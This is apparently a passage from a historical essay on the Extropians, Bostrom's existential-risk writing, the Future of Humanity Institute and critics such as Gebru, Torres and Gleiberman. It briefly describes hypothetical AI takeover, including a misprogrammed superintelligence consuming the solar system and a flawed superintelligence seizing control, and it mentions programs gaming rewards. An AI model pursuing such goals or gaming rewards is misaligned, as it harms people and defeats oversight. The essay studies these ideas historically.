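Under the reorganisation, the Journal of Transhumanism became the Journal of Evolution and Technology. In March 2002 it published Bostrom's "Existential Risks", which introduced the new field's vocabulary. Bostrom was by then a lecturer at Yale, and Oxford's research archive lists the paper as peer reviewed.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He classed a stolen car as personal and endurable, the thinning of the ozone layer as global and endurable, and a genocide as local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

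The Extropian answer to the ozone hole, "We'll fix it", cannot work for an existential disaster because nobody gets a second attempt. Bostrom also doubted that markets would provide enough protection against extinction. Such protection is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so private buyers will buy too little of it.

He divided existential risks into four classes. "Posthuman" here describes beings whom technology has taken far beyond present human limits.

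| Class | Outcome | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Someone deliberately releases self-copying nanotechnology |
| Crunch | Humanity lives on but can never become posthuman | Civilisation collapses and lacks the easily mined fuel to rebuild |
| Shriek | A posthuman world realises only a narrow part of what is desirable | One uploaded mind outgrows all others and imposes its wishes |
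| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on anything but growth |

Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth in his rough ranking of bangs, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that humans live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The makers mistook a subgoal for a supergoal by making the answer the machine's only goal, when they wanted it for some further human purpose.

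Unlike the park benches in Bostrom's 1998 comment, the calculator could come about even if its maker didn't want it. Bostrom also listed "flawed superintelligence" as a "shriek", for cases in which the machine takes over and pursues faulty goals without killing everyone.

Transhumanist values are plainest in Bostrom's category of crunches, which counts permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster even if humanity survives in comfort. By this definition, giving up advanced technology for good does not avoid existential risk, because it guarantees a crunch. Someone who sees nothing wrong with remaining human could agree that every bang is an existential disaster but deny that a crunch is one. This disagreement would have had little effect on Bostrom's priorities at the time, since he thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, but it matters a great deal to anyone considering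 a permanent ban.

His proposals went well beyond the voluntary methods that Extropians preferred. He wanted international regulation of dangerous technologies and, as a last resort, was prepared for a coalition to attack a country that refused to join. He also recommended slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, including superintelligence. But he thought a world government could itself be an existential risk, and classified a repressive one as a possible shriek and one that halts progress as a possible crunch.

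In Bostrom's subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without existential disaster.

### Why safety should come before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003, Bostrom explained why this aim should outweigh nearly everything else. He began with an apparent argument for haste, which is that stars are giving off energy that nobody uses. If humanity could settle the surrounding group of galaxies, then even on his conservative estimate, which assumes ordinary biological people, each second of delay loses a hundred trillion possible lives.

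But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that present decisions might cause would last years or decades, a minute fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

If a settled future would last a billion years, all equally good, starting it a century sooner would gain 100 good years. Cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million would gain, on average, a millionth of a billion years, or 1,000 years, which is ten times as much. At a hundred trillion lives a second, the earlier start gains about 3 × 10^23 lives and the reduction in risk gains about 3 × 10^24. The ratio would be the same with a far smaller population, because it depends on how long the future lasts compared with the delay.

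The calculation holds only if the future is good on balance, people are willing to act on small changes in probability, and lives in the distant future count as much as lives now. If each year were worth 1% less than the year before, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify a delay of only about one year.

Bostrom's result also depends on safety lasting. If humanity faced a new 1% risk of extinction every century forever, it could expect to survive for about 10,000 more years, and removing the risk from one century would be worth a delay of about 100 years. The result therefore best suits dangers that humanity faces only once, which is how Bostrom thought of the arrival of superintelligence.

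The main objection is that nearly all the lives the argument counts belong to people who will never exist if humanity dies out, and many philosophers doubt that failing to create a happy person wrongs or harms anybody. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people alive when it happens.

That change greatly affects how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. If a year's delay is as bad for people now alive as a 0.75% chance of extinction, as estimated earlier, then a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth about sixteen months of delay, compared with Bostrom's figure of ten million years.

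Bostrom replied that people who care only about those already living still have strong reasons to prevent an existential disaster. It would kill those now alive and take away any immensely long lives that technology might have given them. He accepted that speed also matters on this view, because people alive today have to survive until the technology arrives. His reply shows that extinction matters on either view, but in making it he gave up the claim that delay hardly matters.

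In 2002, Bostrom wrote that if a desirable future has to include the people alive at the time, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later could count as a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead. He did not resolve the underlying question of value.

### The institutes

In 2004 Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that took over the Journal of Evolution and Technology. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, when its board declared its mission essentially complete. The World Transhumanist Association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, and Vita-More later led it.

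In March 2009, the board of Humanity+ revised *The Transhumanist Declaration*, which it credits to Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998). The Declaration now lists reducing existential risks among its "urgent priorities", to be "heavily funded". It no longer includes the old clause preferring openness to prohibition. Humanity+ names More and Morrow among the original authors.

By then the research had a base at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and directed until it closed. Sandberg joined him as a researcher, and Hanson was at times an associate. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Hanson, Hughes and Yudkowsky wrote for it, alongside specialists in subjects such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear war. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

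The institute's relations with the university later deteriorated. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

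## How much do historians and critics credit to Extropy?

*A History of Transhumanist Thought*, which Bostrom published in 2005 about the movement he had come from, describes separate clubs in the 1970s and 1980s for people who wanted to freeze the dead, extend life or settle space. These clubs had no common worldview. Bostrom calls the Extropy Institute a "catalyst" that brought such groups together. The institute ran conferences, but he thinks its mailing list was "perhaps most important", because many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s.

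He gives the list ample credit as a meeting place but gives Extropy little credit for ideas about AI. He traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good and says Vinge later discussed it in more detail. He credits Drexler with beginning to chart the strategic problems of nanotechnology. He records little more about the magazine itself than who started it and when.

Bostrom was not a neutral witness, since he had co-founded the organisation that competed with the institute. His recollection is also selective. He names Sandberg, Hanson, Hal Finney and Alexander Chislenko as examples of the "more thoughtful regulars", but not Yudkowsky, who had been arguing on the list since 1996.

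Eighteen years later, Bostrom had a reason to play down the list. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he remembers an unmoderated forum for "science fiction, future technologies, society, and all sorts of random things", to which he "occasionally posted". But even there, he says it served a useful purpose and produced some good ideas, which people later developed elsewhere. His two accounts have opposite slants, so what they agree on deserves some trust. In both, the list brought scattered people together, and a little of what they wrote was worth keeping.

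Jon Evans goes further than calling Extropy a catalyst, since the title of his popular history, *Extropia's Children* (2022), implies that later thinkers inherited ideas from it. The archives show that Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky argued about grey goo on the list in 1997, and Sandberg later worked for Bostrom at Oxford. But these contacts don't establish where they got their ideas, and Bostrom, in his own history, traces the most important one to Good.

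### A change of politics

Historians of political thought have studied the Extropians' views on government and whether the people who came to fear extinction shared them. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Bell and Taillandier used the magazine and the list's archives to place the Extropians in a century of transhumanist politics. (This is Duncan Bell of Cambridge, not Tom W. Bell, the co-founder of *Extropy*.) They begin in Britain after the First World War with the socialist scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, who hoped to redesign human beings and abolish capitalism. They then turn to the biologist Julian Huxley and the futurist FM-2030, and later to More and Bostrom. In this history, *Extropy* was a late and unusually libertarian episode.

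Bell and Taillandier agree that the Extropians played "a significant role" in uniting people who had organised around narrower causes. In the magazine itself, they focus mostly on politics. Max More criticised all formal political organisations, including libertarian parties, and wanted "a politics of individual behaviour". In 1991 Tom Bell proposed a community called Extropia, which he wrote "will not be a State". It would settle in international waters and join a loose alliance of similar communities with free trade and offshore banking. Bell and Taillandier write that most Extropians wanted private firms to take over even policing and national defence.

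On worry about AI, they cite Bostrom's papers. They call his policy proposals "a significant departure" from More's "unconditional rejection of the state", because he wanted states to coordinate against existential risks and was willing to override a country's sovereignty to prevent extinction. For the idea of overriding sovereignty, they point to a predecessor Bostrom acknowledged, Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, published two years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Bostrom also wrote about a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which is sharply at odds with spontaneous order. The singleton might be an AI able to enforce treaties.

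Taillandier (2021) had already divided transhumanism along similar lines in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, whose title echoes the web page that Yudkowsky announced to the list in 1996. She distinguishes "Promethean", "spontaneous" and "scalar" visions of the posthuman future and connects them with different liberal ideas about what drives history. These include individuals' freedom to remake themselves, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of people's interests over the long term. She considers them partly in conflict. The market idea closely resembles the Extropians' spontaneous order, while the adding-up of interests resembles Bostrom's arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste*.

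Her other study of that year, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions. It connects the changing picture of the posthuman with revolutionary change, ethical human enhancement, and reducing existential risk to preserve intelligence and civilisation. Bell and Taillandier also see conservative implications in work that Bostrom wrote with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. The three argued that anyone who dislikes large shifts of wealth and power should value continuity as advanced AI arrives.

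*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes transhumanism as "distinctly schismatic" and says that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil contradict More's core tenets.

These studies give good reason to doubt that concern about extinction came from the magazine's official doctrine, but they are weaker evidence about the list. Bell and Taillandier build their history around six thinkers and say they make no claim to be exhaustive. Because More and Bostrom are their only examples for the 1990s, the decade seems to divide into two camps, one that rejected the state and one that worried about risk. Yudkowsky fits neither camp, since in 1999 he already feared that nanotechnology would kill everyone but also wanted AI's supporters to evade regulation.

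The word "Extropian" is ambiguous here too. Bell and Taillandier count Bostrom among "a group of Extropians" who founded the World Transhumanist Association. He was one in the sense that he posted to the list, but he didn't share the politics they attribute to More. Their bibliography also attributes a 1998 message on the list to "Bostrom, Nick [Tom Morrow]", which seems to conflate Bostrom with *Extropy*'s co-founder.

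### The charge of rebranding

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at Antwerp, saw the new concern with safety as a change in how transhumanists presented their goals. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman 2023), a draft chapter of a longer study, focuses on the movement of that name, which uses evidence and calculation to decide how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Gleiberman calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In this account, transhumanists still wanted superintelligence, enhanced humans and settlements in space, but open enthusiasm for these goals had become a liability, so they learned to talk about saving lives and preventing catastrophe instead.

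Gleiberman calls the tactic inoculation. Someone who admits a project's faults early is harder to attack for them later. A warning that superintelligence might kill everyone also implies that superintelligence is coming and that careful people should be the ones to build it.

One piece of evidence is Hughes's 2002 advice that transhumanists abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe. Another is a fundraising appeal from the same year, in which Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. Gleiberman also invites readers to compare the first issue of *Extropy* with the projects promoted in 2022 by the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by a cryptocurrency exchange that has since collapsed. Bostrom told an interviewer in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence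 were never developed".

This is good evidence that the goals survived. Bostrom had already classed a permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster in 2002. But it is much weaker evidence that the fear of extinction was a disguise. Members of the list were arguing about extinction by nanotechnology in 1997, and Bostrom put extinction into the draft Transhumanist Declaration in March 1998, four years before Hughes gave his advice. The members arguing in 1997 were trying to persuade one another, and had no officials or large donors to reassure.

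Yudkowsky is the hardest case for the theory to explain, since someone secretly promoting AI would be unlikely to ask for a treaty that stops it by force. He still hopes that enhanced human minds will come first, so he remains a transhumanist even though he changed his mind about AI.

The comparison with *Extropy*'s first issue doesn't show that the magazine influenced the Future Fund either. Two lists of futuristic projects can resemble each other because their writers drew on the same books, and the first issue had a print run of only 50 copies. Someone would have to show that the Future Fund's staff had read it, or had learned these ideas from people who had.

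Gleiberman's stronger argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He argues that research into making AI safe and research into making it powerful serve the same project, so sincere donors could speed up a technology that frightens them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million. It also supported the researcher Pieter Abbeel in the name of AI safety, and he later co-founded a company that makes warehouse robots. But this argument concerns what donors did long after *Extropy* had closed, and it would be just as strong if the magazine had never existed.

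### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres place Extropy in a much longer lineage. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmists envision a future for humanity in space similar to the one Extropians imagined. Rationalists formed a community around Yudkowsky's writing on good reasoning. Longtermists think that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

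*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the pair's 2024 paper. They argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, has its moral roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread in the movement, and that it uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

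According to Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, the early members of the movement wanted a posthuman civilisation spread across space, but soon realised that the advanced technology they needed for it might kill everyone. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up the dangerous fields of research. That would have meant giving up the posthuman future as well, so, in Torres's account, the movement studied the risks instead, and AI safety grew out of this work.

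That is a broadly accurate account of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. But Torres goes too far by defining existential catastrophe as any failure to achieve a cosmic utopia, so that "aligned" AI would simply mean AI that delivers one. Bostrom's definition also covers plain extinction, which a person can work to prevent without any interest in utopia.

In another article, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) describes longtermism as "just libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism", built on utilitarian ethics. Both halves of the quoted description are doubtful. Bostrom abandoned the libertarian part when he proposed international regulation backed by force, and longtermism did not add space expansionism, because Extropians already hoped to found stateless societies in space. The utilitarian ethics is what was new. Bell and Taillandier find that More drew on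 Nietzsche, Hayek and Ayn Rand, none of whom would have based ethics on the total welfare of trillions of future people.

Some evidence supports the connection with eugenics, but it comes from older transhumanists. Haldane wanted to prevent "the inevitably inefficient one per cent" from being born, although he also attacked eugenicists who used biology to justify racial inequality. FM-2030 wanted a world body to select stem cells and raise the "quality" of newborn life. More placed himself in a futurist tradition that included FM-2030. But the Extropians rejected state control over people's bodies, and in 1991 More wrote that humans were beginning to question "racism, sexism, and other forms of irrational behaviour", a trend that transhumanists would encourage.

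In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) goes beyond ancestry and uses "digital eugenics" for the hope of replacing biological humans with uploaded minds or independent AIs. The older eugenicists wanted some groups to dominate within the human species, whereas these transhumanists would replace the species. That description fits Yudkowsky's hopes in 1999 well, but it doesn't fit the fear that later replaced them.

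#### The reply from Brennan

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts part of the thesis. Brennan points out that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree completely about whether AI will be a disaster, but share assumptions that most people would find strange. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon be very odd, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because they all believe in elections.

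Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Similarly, den Otter, Hanson and Yudkowsky read the same messages on the Extropians list but came to incompatible conclusions about superintelligence, so belonging to the list shows what people were exposed to but not what they believed. Brennan's own glossary adds to the confusion by defining extropianism as a wish to settle space and create new kinds of minds, without mentioning More's politics.

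Brennan also says that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That is true for someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years, who needs no theory about future generations to object. But philosophy does matter when the risk is smaller, because how long a delay is justified then depends heavily on whether future people count.

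This history doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because an argument can be sound whatever its author's politics. But where the belief came from matters when people cite agreement as evidence. If a hundred people fear AI because they all learned the same argument from the same community, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached that conclusion independently.

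### The message of 1996

Critics who connect existential-risk research with racism often cite a message that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996, while he was a student in London. The Daily Beast reported that, in a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom had made the message public himself in January 2023 because he had heard that somebody was searching the archives for embarrassing material and wanted to publish it first.

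In his apology, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said it didn't represent his views "then or now". He added that he had apologised within 24 hours in 1996. He attributed differences in people's cognitive capacity partly to unequal access to education, nutrients and health care. He said he had no expertise or particular interest in the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and would leave that debate to others. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", though he favoured wide parental choice in genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

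He firmly rejected the message but didn't say that the claim about race was false. Oxford investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

Bostrom's message shows that a future leader of the field could write such a thing on the list. The claim about race is no less racist for appearing in a discussion of offensive communication. But the message can't show how common such views were, because people went looking for it once Bostrom became famous, and the archive of an unmoderated list is large. A fair sample of messages about race, and the replies to them, would reveal much more about the Extropians. The message has no bearing on whether a machine with badly chosen goals would be dangerous.

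### Warnings that came before *Extropy*

Warnings about intelligent machines long predate the Extropians. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, published a timeline of early ideas about AI risk that includes Samuel Butler, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Good and Vinge. Butler, an English novelist, suggested in 1863 that machines were evolving and would eventually rule over people. Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentioned Butler in 1951 when he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control.

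Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closer to the modern problem in 1960. He warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Bostrom's solar-system calculator is an example of a machine given the wrong purpose.

Good had also thought about control. In a 1965 publication, when More was a baby, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Bostrom's history quotes the famous remark but leaves out the condition.

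Vinge's essay didn't come from the Extropians either. *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) began as a talk at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version. The essay already asked whether people could avoid progress toward superhuman intelligence or, if not, guide it.

Some later work on AI safety has separate roots in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or trial and error. Researchers in that field have to deal with programs that earn a reward without doing the intended task, a problem they can notice without having heard of the Singularity. However, funding connects this work to the transhumanists' successors. Gleiberman reports that Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch a centre at Berkeley for research on AI that remains compatible with human interests.

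All this rules out *Extropy* as the source of the basic worry. But being first is a poor measure of influence, since Good's warning had been in print for 35 years before Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to act on it. How people came to the subject also matters, and many started with neither Good nor *Extropy*. Torres discovered transhumanism in about 2006 through Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Torres also quotes a *New York Times* profile from November 2026, which describes Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, enthusing to a friend about the same book in 2007. The profile names Yudkowsky as another major influence on Amodei, and Yudkowsky had worked out many of his early ideas in arguments on the Extropians list.
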